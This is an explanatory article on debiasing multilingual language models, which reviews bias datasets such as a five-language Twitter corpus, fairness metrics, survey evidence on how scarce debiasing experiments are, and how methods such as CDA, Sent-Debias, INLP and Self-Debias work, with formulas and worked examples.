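# Debiasing language models beyond English: scarce methods, lists of sensitive terms, and the alternatives

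## Sensitive attributes, debiasing and multilingual models

Language models learn prejudices from the text they are trained on. Debiasing means changing the training data, the model or its output so that results depend less on sensitive attributes. These are characteristics, such as gender, race, religion or age, on which a system should not treat people unequally. Most debiasing research concerns English, and many of its methods need word lists that people must make by hand for each language.

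Hate-speech filters, which decide which posts a platform deletes, show the kind of bias that debiasing aims to remove, because they can wrongly flag harmless posts from one group of people more often than from another. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, gathered tweets in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish that earlier projects had labelled hateful or harmless. They estimated each user's age, gender, race and country from the public profile, then trained several classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) for each language. For one classifier, a recurrent neural network, the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged differed between younger and older users by 11.8 percentage points in English, 18.5 in Italian, 8.9 in Polish, 8.3 in Spanish and 4.5 in Portuguese. The published figures give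 only the size of each difference, so it is unclear which age group was wrongly flagged more often.

Training one model on all five languages does not remove the differences between them. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, trained such a model on the same tweets. Before any debiasing, the difference by author age was 5.8 points in English, 17.9 in Portuguese and 0.1 in Polish. The Portuguese and Polish figures may be unreliable. The corpus has only 1,852 Portuguese tweets, and if 15% are set aside for testing, as Huang and colleagues did, one extra mistake changes a group's rate by about a point. There are more Polish tweets, but they come from only 86 accounts.

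Face-analysis software guessed the age, race and gender tags from profile photos. When crowd workers checked 50 users per language, the software matched their judgement for 82.8% of users on age, 88.4% on race and 94.4% on gender. Huang and colleagues deliberately avoided guessing the tags from the tweets, because any difference in how the classifier treated the groups might then have come from the wording used to sort users into them.

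### The group a text mentions and the group its author belongs to

Those tags record who wrote a tweet. Other studies ask whom a text is about, and the same phrase, "sensitive attribute", covers both.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) studied the groups mentioned in sentences, so they didn't need to know who wrote them. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, an English test suite for hate-speech detection, and compared versions that differed only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. All four large language models they tested scored above 95% on the suite as a whole, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

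In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) distinguish the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the speaker. They object to gendered word lists partly because the lists don't distinguish these roles. For example, "her" in "Her doctor was late" refers to a woman but doesn't indicate whether a man or a woman wrote the sentence.

A term list is a hand-made list of words that name or signal a sensitive attribute; some papers call it a dictionary or lexicon. A program can search a text for listed words such as "she" or "Muslim", but it misses many less direct signals. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), researchers deleted first names and words such as "he", "her" and "Mrs" from English online biographies. A classifier trained on the remaining text still guessed the person's gender correctly 68.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

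With authors the list has no direct hold at all. People do leave traces of themselves in their wording, and Huang and colleagues could predict age, race and gender from English tweets better than chance. But the traces are unreliable. In their data certain racial and sexist slurs pointed to white authors, whereas an earlier study, which had inferred race from the text itself, tied the same kinds of words to Black authors. Anyone who wants to debias by author therefore usually needs a demographic label, a tag on a text that gives the sensitive attribute of its author. (The term also covers tags for the person a text describes, as in the biographies.)

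The two meanings are sometimes hard to separate. The models that Wang and Song tested also seemed at first to raise more false alarms for some of the mentioned groups than for others. Most of that difference disappeared once every group appeared in the same sentences. It came from reclaimed slurs, insulting words that members of a group use about themselves, which the test suite contains for only some groups. Whether such a word is an insult depends largely on who is speaking, so a list could find the word but couldn't settle that question.

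### What a multilingual model shares between languages

A language model turns each word or sentence into a representation, a vector of numbers. In BERT, a widely studied model from 2018, this vector has 768 entries. Texts that the model treats as similar get vectors that lie close together, so bias can show up in the distances between vectors. For example, the vector for "nurse" may lie closer to those of feminine words than to those of masculine ones. Several debiasing methods work directly on these vectors.

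BERT learns its representations in pre-training, by predicting words hidden in a huge amount of ordinary, unlabelled text. A developer then fine-tunes the model into a classifier by training it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as tweets marked hateful or harmless. A debiasing method can act before, during or after either stage, and bias from pre-training tends to remain after fine-tuning.

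A multilingual model is trained in the same way, but on text in many languages. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages; XLM-R and Aya are later examples. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* that such models transfer surprisingly well between languages, even without translated sentence pairs to learn from. Sentences with similar meanings tend to receive similar vectors whatever their language, so a classifier fine-tuned on English tweets can also be useful for Spanish ones. Debiasing might transfer in the same way, with data in one language (the source language) making the model fairer in another (the target language). Bias might transfer too, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did.

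Some languages share more than others. In tests where a program must match words with their translations, Xu and colleagues report accuracy above 80% for similar languages and below 40% for distant ones. Adding languages helps those with little text up to a point, after which overall performance falls.

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) provides more direct evidence on bias. The researchers searched three recent models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for the neurons that contribute most to stereotyped answers. English and Chinese seemed to share more of these neurons than English and Filipino did. If that holds more widely, removing a bias in English would help least in the languages with the least text, where making new lists and labels is also hardest.

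### Two things called bias

Surveys of multilingual models use the word "bias" for two problems. Xu and colleagues use "demographic bias" for a model's unequal treatment of social groups and "language bias" for its worse performance in some languages than in others. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, use only the first sense, defining social bias as inequality in a model's outcomes or performance across social groups. They distinguish representational harm, such as repeating stereotypes about a group, from allocational harm, such as distributing jobs or other opportunities unfairly. By contrast, Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023), in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, count a model's worse performance for speakers of low-resource languages (those with little digital text) as an allocational harm too.

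Language models still perform much worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar, gives average translation scores of 0.85 for high-resource languages and 0.51 for low-resource ones. The low-resource average was 0.33 for the earliest models in the comparison and is about 0.74 for the best recent ones, so the gap is closing. But closing it is a different task from debiasing, since a model may improve greatly in Swahili and still treat Swahili-speaking men and women unequally.

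A classifier can look fair because it performs poorly. A filter that flags nothing, for example, treats everyone alike. Huang and colleagues' English BERT classifier came close to this. It scored 0.581 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and its false alarms differed by only 1.2 points between author age groups, against 11.8 for the much more accurate recurrent network. Across all their classifiers and languages, they found no significant link between performance and bias, so bad models do not reliably look fair. Still, a fairness figure means little without the accuracy figure, especially in languages where models are weak.

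### How researchers measure unfairness

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that a filter flags as hateful. If a filter flags 12 of 100 harmless posts by older authors and 5 of 100 by younger ones, the rates are 12% and 5%, a gap of 7 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues report a slightly different quantity, the false positive equality difference (FPED). It adds up how far each group's rate lies from the overall rate:

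$$FPED = \sum_{d} |FPR_d - FPR|$$

Here *d* runs over the groups, and FPR without an index is the false positive rate for all groups combined. With two groups, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so their distances from it add up to the gap between them, which is 7 points in the example. The figures for younger and older authors can therefore be read as plain gaps. This does not hold for three or more groups, and the sum tends to grow with the number of groups. That makes it a bad basis for comparing, say, a two-way split by gender with a four-way split by race.

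A classifier can do as much harm by missing a real case as by raising a false alarm. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that a classifier finds, and the TPR gap is the difference in that rate between two groups. In *Bias in Bios*, a classifier that guessed occupations from biographies recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a TPR gap of 16.5 points. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would have made an existing imbalance worse, because women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified.

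These gaps compare different texts by or about different people. Another test is to swap the gender in a text and see whether the model's answer changes. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) calls the comparison of groups statistical and the swap causal, and defines a false positive gap for each. *Bias in Bios* removed first names from biographies and swapped the other gender words, which changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with its simplest classifier and for 12.2% with another. Such a swap requires knowing which words to exchange, so in a new language a term list may be necessary to measure the bias, even before any attempt to remove it.

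A third family of measures needs no classifier and looks at the language model's own preferences. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, collected 1,508 pairs of English sentences from crowd workers in the United States. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a group; one pair has a scientific discovery nobody would expect from "a female astrophysicist" in one version and from "a male astrophysicist" in the other. The test asks which sentence the model finds more probable. Since some names and group words are simply commoner than others, the calculation leaves them out. It hides each of the remaining words in turn, takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden word, and adds up the results:

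$$score(S) = \sum_{i} \log P(u_i \mid U_{\setminus u_i}, M)$$

*M* stands for the words that differ between the two sentences, *U* for the words they share, and *u<sub>i</sub>* for the shared word hidden at that step. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which a model prefers the more stereotyped sentence. A model without these stereotypes should score 50%, and a score further from 50% indicates a stronger bias. BERT scored 60.5%.

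Preferences in opposite directions cancel out in this number, so a model can score 50% overall while showing strong stereotypes about particular groups. The sentences also express American prejudices, and Ramesh and colleagues cite criticism that some of the pairs make no logical sense or contain no valid stereotype. Translating the sentences does not fix any of these problems.

### The claim that methods are lacking

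Lin and colleagues wrote in March 2023 that "there is a lack of methods for debiasing multilingual datasets", because most work on multilingual fairness had gone into building corpora. They added that fairness methods for single languages rely on outside resources, such as dictionaries of sensitive attributes, and scale poorly.

The remark appears in their description of baselines and explains why they compared their new method, which uses demographic labels instead of a dictionary, with only five others. Two of the five were ordinary BERT classifiers with no debiasing, one trained on each language separately and one on all languages together. Two used adversarial training, which disturbs the model's representations so that it cannot easily identify the author's group. The fifth was Sent-Debias, an existing method for sentence representations.

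They did not survey the field, and the passage contains no count of methods and no test of how well dictionaries scale. They were also proposing an alternative, which gave them an interest in the answer. The remark could still be right, but its parts need separate evidence. Methods could be scarce for reasons unrelated to dictionaries, and a dictionary could be inconvenient to translate and still work.

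## Why there are more multilingual bias datasets than debiasing methods

The best evidence that debiasing methods are scarce comes from a review by Gamboa and colleagues, in which 74 of 106 papers (69.81%) on social bias in multilingual and non-English language models reported no attempt to reduce the bias.

The search for papers covered the ACL Anthology (the main archive of research on language technology), the engineering library IEEE Xplore, and the proceedings of the NeurIPS, FAccT and AIES conferences. A paper qualified if it had appeared by the end of 2024 and its title or abstract contained "bias", "fair", "toxic", "harm" or "stereotyp" together with a word such as "multilingual" or the name of a language. Removing papers about other kinds of bias, such as statistical bias, left 106, of which 97 came from the ACL Anthology.

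The other 32 papers tried to reduce bias, but they don't necessarily represent 32 new methods, because the category is broad enough to include the release of Aya, a general-purpose model. In 28 of the 32, the researchers changed the data or the representations rather than the training procedure or the output. Eleven papers used projection, which removes the directions in a model's representations along which an attribute such as gender varies. Gamboa and colleagues take projection's popularity as a sign that the field still relies on techniques from an older generation of language models.

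The review gives no comparable figure for English. If most papers on English models also measure bias without trying to reduce it, the imbalance is common to bias research in general and may have little to do with the difficulties of other languages.

### Which languages and biases the papers covered

The 106 papers used 124 tests of bias. Many tests cover several languages, and counting each language separately gives 376 tests in 67 languages. Chinese had the most (30), followed by Spanish (28), French and German (24 each) and Arabic (20). Indo-European languages accounted for 64% of the total. A common ranking sorts languages into six classes by available data and tools, and about 70% of the tests were in languages from the top two classes. Of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, 19 had fewer than ten tests, and five of those, including Hausa and Javanese, had none.

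Ninety-two papers (86.79%) covered gender, and 72 treated it only as male or female. Religion, caste, age and the other characteristics received far less attention.

Only eight studies measured how well a model performed a practical task, such as sorting texts, for different groups. Most studies examined vectors, word probabilities or generated text. Gamboa and colleagues cite research that found only a weak link between measures of vectors and probabilities and a model's behaviour in practical tasks. A debiasing method could therefore score well on most of these tests without making a hate-speech filter any fairer.

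### What the count leaves out

The search did not cover ICLR or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, or any databases in other languages. Researchers often present new training techniques at such conferences, so the search could have missed more methods than datasets. It probably didn't miss many, though, because it found no papers at NeurIPS, a similar conference.

No later count seems to exist. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (September 2026) still cites Gamboa and colleagues for the statement that debiasing experiments are scarce. Another review, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), covers nearly 300 papers on the safety of language models but also stops at 2024. It describes a growing gap between English and other languages, where even languages with plenty of data receive little attention.

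Researchers have continued to publish bias tests and debiasing methods since then. In their 2026 study of neurons, Gamboa and colleagues cite Filipino and Pakistani versions of BBQ, an English question-answering test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) adds tests for Basque. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) proposes a debiasing method for multilingual models, and *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) tries existing methods on Maltese. It is unknown whether the share of papers that attempt debiasing has risen since 2024.

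### How Huang and colleagues built the Twitter corpus

The multilingual Twitter corpus of 2020 shows that a dataset can take a lot of work and still be uneven across languages. Huang and colleagues asked for 16 existing hate-speech datasets and obtained seven, three in English and one each in Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They then collected the tweets again through Twitter's interface, along with the public profiles of the users who posted them.

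Huang and colleagues used Face++, a commercial service, to guess users' age, race and gender from their profile photos. If a photo showed several people, they used the first face that Face++ returned. They dropped users who looked younger than 13. To find each user's country, they looked up coordinates or a place name from the profile in Google Maps.

Next they reduced each attribute to two groups. Race became white or non-white, and country became the main country for that language or anywhere else. They split age at the median, apparently a separate one for each language. The median was 43 in the Italian data and 26 in the Portuguese, so a 30-year-old would count as young in Italian and old in Portuguese. Age gaps in different languages therefore compare different groups.

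The table gives the size of each part of the corpus. The last three columns show how often Face++ agreed with the crowd workers for each language.

| Language | Users | Tweets | Hateful tweets | Agreement on age | Agreement on race | Agreement on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64,067 | 83,077 | 37.0% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| Italian | 3,810 | 5,671 | 19.5% | 82% | 96% | 98% |
| Polish | 86 | 10,919 | 8.9% | 88% | 96% | 98% |
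| Portuguese | 600 | 1,852 | 20.5% | 82% | 78% | 92% |
| Spanish | 4,600 | 4,831 | 39.7% | 76% | 82% | 90% |

The English part has about 45 times as many tweets as the Portuguese part, which contains only about 380 hateful ones. The Polish tweets come from just 86 users, who contributed 127 each on average, compared with 1.3 in English, because the source dataset concentrated on popular accounts. Huang and colleagues split the tweets at random into training and test sets, so most Polish authors must have ended up in both. A classifier could then learn the habits of particular people, and a difference between older and younger Polish authors might be due to a few accounts.

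The agreement figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look. Only 50 users were checked per language, so one disagreement changes a figure by two percentage points. The high score for race in Italian is also weak evidence, because Face++ classed 98% of the Italian users as white, and a program that labelled everybody white would have done about as well. Agreement was lowest in Portuguese, where the two groups were almost equal in size. The crowd workers also saw the same photos as the software, so they could judge whether Face++ classified a face as a person would, but they couldn't know a user's real age or how the user would describe their own race.

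Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the tags contain errors, which may be more common for some groups than for others. They argue that the tags are still useful, because a classifier that treats two groups differently is biased in some way even if the groups don't exactly match their labels. That argument is reasonable for detecting bias but less helpful for measuring it, since random errors mix the two groups and make the difference between them look smaller than it is.

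Guessing attributes from the photos required no word list or other resource in the authors' language, but the corpus did need tweets in each language that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) introduces a newer dataset that avoids guessing from faces. It is drawn from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and has verified attributes, and it includes text written by Russian speakers rather than translations.

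### Does debiasing lack data?

Gamboa and colleagues suggest one possible reason so few papers try to reduce bias. Many methods made for English need datasets to balance the training text or fine-tune the model, and most other languages don't have suitable ones.

There is good evidence that data are scarce. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025) cites a classification that puts 88.38% of the world's languages in a "left behind" group for research attention and technical resources, and only 0.28% in the top group.

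It is less clear that the shortage explains the missing experiments. Das and colleagues themselves studied Bengali, which has more than 260 million speakers but few language-technology resources. They still found 19 Bengali datasets for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They fine-tuned two language models on each dataset and compared how the resulting 38 classifiers scored similar sentences with different cues to gender, religion or nationality. Of these classifiers, 61% gave significantly higher scores to male identities and 24% to female ones. The researchers measured these biases and traced their origins, but didn't try to remove them.

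Sentiment labels don't include the author's gender or religion, so the 19 datasets would not be enough for some debiasing methods. But the researchers already had matching sentences for different groups, and other methods need little more than that. A lack of data therefore can't fully explain why they measured bias without trying to reduce it.

The languages in the review also suggest that a lack of data is not the main obstacle to debiasing. Most of the tests were in languages with comparatively plentiful data, such as Chinese, Spanish, French and German, yet about 70% of the papers attempted no debiasing. If data were the main obstacle, debiasing should be much more common in papers on those languages than in papers on languages such as Swahili. Gamboa and colleagues have released their notes on each paper, so someone could check whether it is.

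### Does measurement have to come first?

Another explanation is that researchers must measure a bias before they can show they have reduced it. On this view, the field is young and methods will follow once enough tests exist. This is plausible for languages that have no tests. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* notes that most low-resource languages, and most languages without grammatical gender, still lack their own tests for gender bias.

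But it doesn't explain the 74 papers, nearly all of which had a test and could have used it to evaluate debiasing. In English, debiasing didn't come years after measurement either, since Bolukbasi and colleagues published ways to measure and remove gender bias in word vectors in the same 2016 paper. If the explanation were right, the share of papers with debiasing experiments should also rise as tests accumulate. Gamboa and colleagues show that the number of papers on bias beyond English has been rising, but they don't give the share with debiasing for each year, so for now the explanation is conjecture.

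### Is it cheaper to translate a test?

Researchers who want to study bias in a new language can start from an English test. In the review, 35 papers adapted an existing test and 26 combined adapted and original material, together 58% of the total. Researchers used machine translation or other language software to help with about a quarter of the tests. One person can cover several languages this way. Liang (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, translated the BBQ questions and a word list from English into Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish.

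There is evidence that translation is common, but we can only guess that it's common because it takes little work, or that debiasing takes more, because none of these studies compares the two. The answer isn't obvious, since a word list translated for a test could also be used for debiasing, but debiasing also requires altering a model and checking that it still works.

Translating a bias test well takes a lot of work because stereotypes, as well as grammar, differ between countries. For example, a test made in the United States contains a stereotype linking drug use to poverty, while Korean researchers found that people in Korea associate it with the upper classes. To collect Hindi examples of gender bias, Hada and colleagues (2024) held workshops with women in rural India. Such care may be unusual. Gamboa and colleagues found a detailed account of cultural differences for only 45 of the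 124 tests, although researchers may have considered more than they wrote down.

Reviewers' attitudes may also discourage work on other languages. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) examines peer reviews for comments that judge a paper by the language it studies instead of its methods. The rate was 0.37% in reviews of papers on English and 14.79% in reviews of papers on a single other language. This could help explain why there is little research beyond English. It would explain why that research produces more datasets than methods only if reviewers were harder on methods, which the figures don't measure.

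### Methods that existed before March 2023

Several teams had published multilingual debiasing methods since 2019, so Lin and colleagues' claim that such methods were lacking is true only if "lacking" means few rather than none.

The earliest methods worked on word vectors. Zhou and colleagues (2019) separated the grammatical gender of a noun from the gender of the people it refers to, which are mixed together in the vectors of a language like Spanish. The word for water, *agua*, is grammatically feminine but has nothing to do with women. They proposed ways to reduce bias in such vectors and checked that the vectors still worked for translating words. Ramesh and colleagues point out that tests on practical tasks would be needed to confirm the benefit. Gonen and colleagues (2019) removed the effects of grammatical gender from Italian and German vectors, though these effects are only partly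 a social bias. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020) adapted English methods to Dutch.

Other methods involved more than one language. Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied English, Spanish, German and French, and found that balancing the training text could reduce gender bias. Sheng Liang and colleagues (2020) used English data to remove gender bias from a multilingual model and found that the method also worked in Chinese. Sent-Debias, which Lin and colleagues used for comparison, comes from a different team. Ahn and Oh (2021) worked on ethnic bias in BERT, which varied by language.

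The closest predecessor was a 2022 method by Xiaolei Huang, who was also first author on the Twitter corpus paper. It reduced gender bias in text classifiers for English, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, four of the five languages that Lin and colleagues used. Huang compared it with adversarial training, with hiding words associated with particular groups, and with giving less weight to training examples that might cause bias. Lin and colleagues didn't compare their method with Huang's. This omission is more serious than the loose wording of their remark, because it leaves open whether their method was better than the nearest existing one.

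Even so, the list is short, and most of the methods on it dealt with gender and covered only a few European languages. Several worked on word vectors that newer models had already replaced. Lin and colleagues wanted to make one classifier fairer in several languages by authors' age, race and country as well as gender, so they had few methods to choose from.

### Which gaps have narrowed since 2023

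Ramesh and colleagues surveyed the same field in 2023. The gaps they listed included a lack of datasets for measuring fairness in some very widely spoken languages, and they named Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian as having few or none. Gamboa and colleagues counted 16 tests for Hindi, 20 for Arabic and nine for Indonesian by the end of 2024, so this gap has narrowed. The improvement may be smaller than it seems, because the two reviews counted differently. Ramesh and colleagues listed only seven datasets, all multilingual, while the later figures include tests for single languages and some from before 2023.

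Tests have also become broader. SeeGULL Multilingual (2024) covers stereotypes in 20 languages, and MBBQ (2024) has the same questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish so that researchers can compare the answers. Some newer Indian tests include caste, which English tests leave out.

Less has changed in the kinds of bias that researchers study. Ramesh and colleagues criticised the field for concentrating on gender, rarely studying people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and running too few tests with practical tasks. Two years later, Gamboa and colleagues made the same three criticisms. Ramesh and colleagues also found no work on bias in code-switching, where people mix languages within a conversation or sentence, and the later review has no category for it.

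Debiasing has advanced a little. Ramesh and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the English experiments in other languages, and a few have done so, in languages such as Maltese. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) tests debiasing methods in a low-resource setting, which earlier studies had neglected. But *From Measurement to Mitigation* still describes most work on measuring and reducing bias as focused on English.

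The two reviews recommend different next steps. Gamboa and colleagues want tests for more languages and cultures, along with more debiasing. Ramesh and colleagues doubt that anyone can build fairness datasets for every language and culture, and argue that both measurement and debiasing must rely less on such datasets. If they are right, a debiasing method that needs new hand-made material for each language will always leave out most languages.

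## How debiasing methods use lists of sensitive terms

English debiasing methods differ in how much they depend on term lists. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and Sent-Debias require one. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) needs demographic labels, which researchers sometimes make with a list. Self-Debias needs only a written description of the bias, and dropout regularisation needs neither words nor labels.

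Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared all five methods on the same language models. Their appendix prints the short list of terms they used for CDA, Sent-Debias and INLP. It has 57 pairs of gender words, such as "he/she", "uncle/aunt" and "policeman/policewoman". It also has six sets of three words for religion, such as "synagogue, church, mosque", and six for race, such as "Africa, America, China".

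### CDA swaps listed words

CDA changes a model's training text. A program finds sentences that contain a listed word and adds a copy of each with the word's partner in its place. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia sentence about "the man who pioneered the church", to which CDA adds a copy about a woman. Across the two versions, "pioneered" appears equally often with either gender, so a model trained on both is less likely to associate the word with men.

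The list has to contain pairs, because the program needs both the word to find and its replacement. Even in English, the right replacement can depend on the sentence. In the list that Meade and colleagues used, "her" is paired with both "him" and "his", so a program has to identify the grammatical role of "her" before swapping it. The racial list includes "black" and "white", and a program that ignores context would also swap these words in descriptions of cars and walls.

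Webster and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on text with the swapped copies added, then tested whether it linked occupations with gender. In one test, the model rated how similar "A nurse is walking" was to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The difference between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in the occupation at 0.56 for ordinary BERT and at 0.06 for BERT trained with CDA. The 0.06 figure varied a lot between training runs, but the drop is large. BERT trained with CDA also did as well as ordinary BERT on the ordinary version of the task.

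Further training a finished model on the swapped sentences alone changed the associations more, but it sometimes went too far, and the model began to link occupations with the opposite gender.

Their word list contained no first names, which limited CDA's effect in another test. BERT completed sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college", and the researchers counted the completions that were significantly more common for one gender. CDA reduced the average count per sentence template from 1.0 to 0.1 when the sentences referred to people by gendered nouns from the list, such as "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 when they used first names.

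To test whether CDA can help with words outside its list, Webster and colleagues swapped only names beginning with A to M. The most successful version replaced each name with one of a randomly chosen gender. The count for A–M names fell from 3.9 to 1.2, and the count for N–Z names, which the program never swapped, fell from 2.5 to 2.0. Some of the benefit spread to names outside the list, but most of it was limited to the listed names.

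Webster and colleagues point out that the tests on which CDA did best used the same list of gendered terms as CDA itself. CDA didn't help on the real biographies in *Bias in Bios*. The TPR gap there tends to grow with the share of women in an occupation, and the slope of that relation rose from 0.29 to 0.32 with CDA. Webster and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because they found errors in the dataset's labels. Researchers are still working on CDA, for instance in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

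### Sent-Debias subtracts a direction

Sent-Debias corrects the vectors that a trained model produces and leaves the training text unchanged. Liang, Li and colleagues developed it in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) from the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues for word vectors. They collected sentences containing listed words from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews. They then made a counterpart of each sentence by swapping the listed word, as in CDA, and ran both versions through the model to get a vector for each.

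The two sentences differ only in the listed word, so the differences between their vectors should show how the model encodes gender. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical procedure, finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Liang and colleagues took the first few of these directions as the bias subspace. From every new sentence vector they subtracted the part that lies in this subspace:

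$$\hat{h} = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle h, v_j \rangle v_j$$

Here *h* is the original vector and *ĥ* the debiased one. The *k* directions *v<sub>j</sub>* each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The dot product ⟨*h*, *v<sub>j</sub>*⟩ measures how far *h* extends along *v<sub>j</sub>*. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package of fairness methods, describes the subspace as usually one-dimensional. Its version of Sent-Debias still requires the user to supply a list of word pairs.

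To illustrate the subtraction in two dimensions, suppose a sentence has the vector *h* = (2, 1) and the bias direction is *v* = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

$$\langle h, v \rangle = 2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 2.2$$

$$\hat{h} = (2, 1) - 2.2 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.24, -0.32)$$

The dot product of the new vector with *v* is 0.192 − 0.192 = 0, so nothing remains along the bias direction. Suppose the same sentence with "she" instead of "he" has the vector (0.4, −0.2). This vector differs from *h* by exactly two units along *v*, so the subtraction also turns it into (0.24, −0.32). The two sentences now have the same vector, and the model can no longer distinguish them. In this small example, the subtraction also removes most of *h*, whose length falls from about 2.24 to 0.4. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing one direction leaves 767.

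Sent-Debias uses the list only to find *v*. It then applies the formula to every sentence, including those without a listed word, so it can affect how a model treats "nurse" even though "nurse" isn't on the list. But a badly chosen list damages every sentence vector, because the formula removes the same wrong direction from all of them.

Liang and colleagues measured bias by comparing how close sentences about men and women lay to sentences about subjects such as careers and family. BERT's average effect size, where 0 means no difference, was 0.354 before debiasing. Sent-Debias reduced it to 0.256 when they put the listed words into natural sentences, and to 0.298 when they used simple made-up sentences such as "This is a ...". Sent-Debias therefore works best with plenty of varied text as well as a list.

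Debiasing reduced accuracy on a sentiment task from 92.7% to 89.1%, possibly because Liang and colleagues debiased every sentence. They had no reliable way to identify sentences that should keep their gender because it is part of the meaning, such as their example, "she gave birth to me."

### INLP learns directions from labels

INLP also removes directions from vectors, but it uses classifiers to find them. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) first train a linear classifier, which predicts an attribute such as gender from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. The weights define a direction, and subtracting the part of each vector that lies along it, as in the example above, leaves this classifier unable to predict the attribute.

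Other directions may still encode gender, so the researchers train a second classifier on the corrected vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier can predict gender better than chance. For BERT's vectors of biographies, they used 300 classifiers.

To train these classifiers, INLP needs a set of vectors with a label for each, and the labels can come from any source. In an experiment on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues used just two words, taking the direction from "she" to "he" and labelling the 7,500 words furthest towards each end as female or male. For whole texts, they used datasets that already had labels: biographies tagged with the person's gender, and tweets tagged as African American or Standard American English, which served as a sign of the author's race. Meade and colleagues used their term list to sort Wikipedia sentences by whether they contained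 a male word, a female word or neither, and trained the classifiers to tell these groups apart.

INLP worked well on labelled texts, but it made the classifiers less accurate. When a classifier predicted occupations from BERT's vectors of the biographies, INLP reduced the TPR gap between men and women from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, using an average that gives large gaps more weight. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. For the tweets, the classifier had to recognise positive and negative sentiment. Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately skewed the training data so that one dialect group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and the other 80% of the negative ones. INLP reduced the TPR gap from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

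They also compared learned directions with hand-picked ones. After they removed ten directions based on word pairs such as "woman/man" and "mary/john" from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier could still separate male-leaning from female-leaning words with 80.7% accuracy. After ten rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 54.4%, close to chance. The test favours INLP, which had trained on the same kind of labels, but the large difference suggests that models encode gender in many ways that people wouldn't think to list.

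INLP only protects against linear classifiers. After 35 rounds of INLP on the word vectors, a small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this weakness by using neural networks to find what to remove. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaces the 35 rounds with a single well-chosen projection, which blocks linear classifiers about as well and disturbs the other information in the vectors less, though INLP did better on one test of gender associations.

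### Self-Debias uses a written description

Self-Debias works while a model generates text, and changes neither its parameters nor its vectors. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, make the model predict each next word twice. The first time, it receives the ordinary text. The second time, the text follows a sentence designed to encourage bias, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". If a word becomes more likely after this sentence, the program treats it as suspect and reduces its original probability:

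$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto \alpha(\Delta) \cdot p(w)$$

Here *p*(*w*) is the word's ordinary probability, and Δ is *p*(*w*) minus the word's probability after the added sentence. If Δ is zero or positive, *α* is 1 and the word keeps its probability. If Δ is negative, *α* equals *e*<sup>λΔ</sup>, where λ sets the strength of the correction. For example, if the added sentence raises an insult's probability from 0.10 to 0.16, Δ is −0.06. With λ = 10, *α* is about 0.55, which lowers the ordinary probability from 0.10 to 0.055. With λ = 50, *α* is about 0.05, which lowers it to 0.005. The program then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

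Schick and colleagues explain that they encourage bias to remove it because language models often misunderstood the word "not". They add that even a person who read "The following text is not racist" would expect the text to concern racism, so the instruction would distort ordinary sentences.

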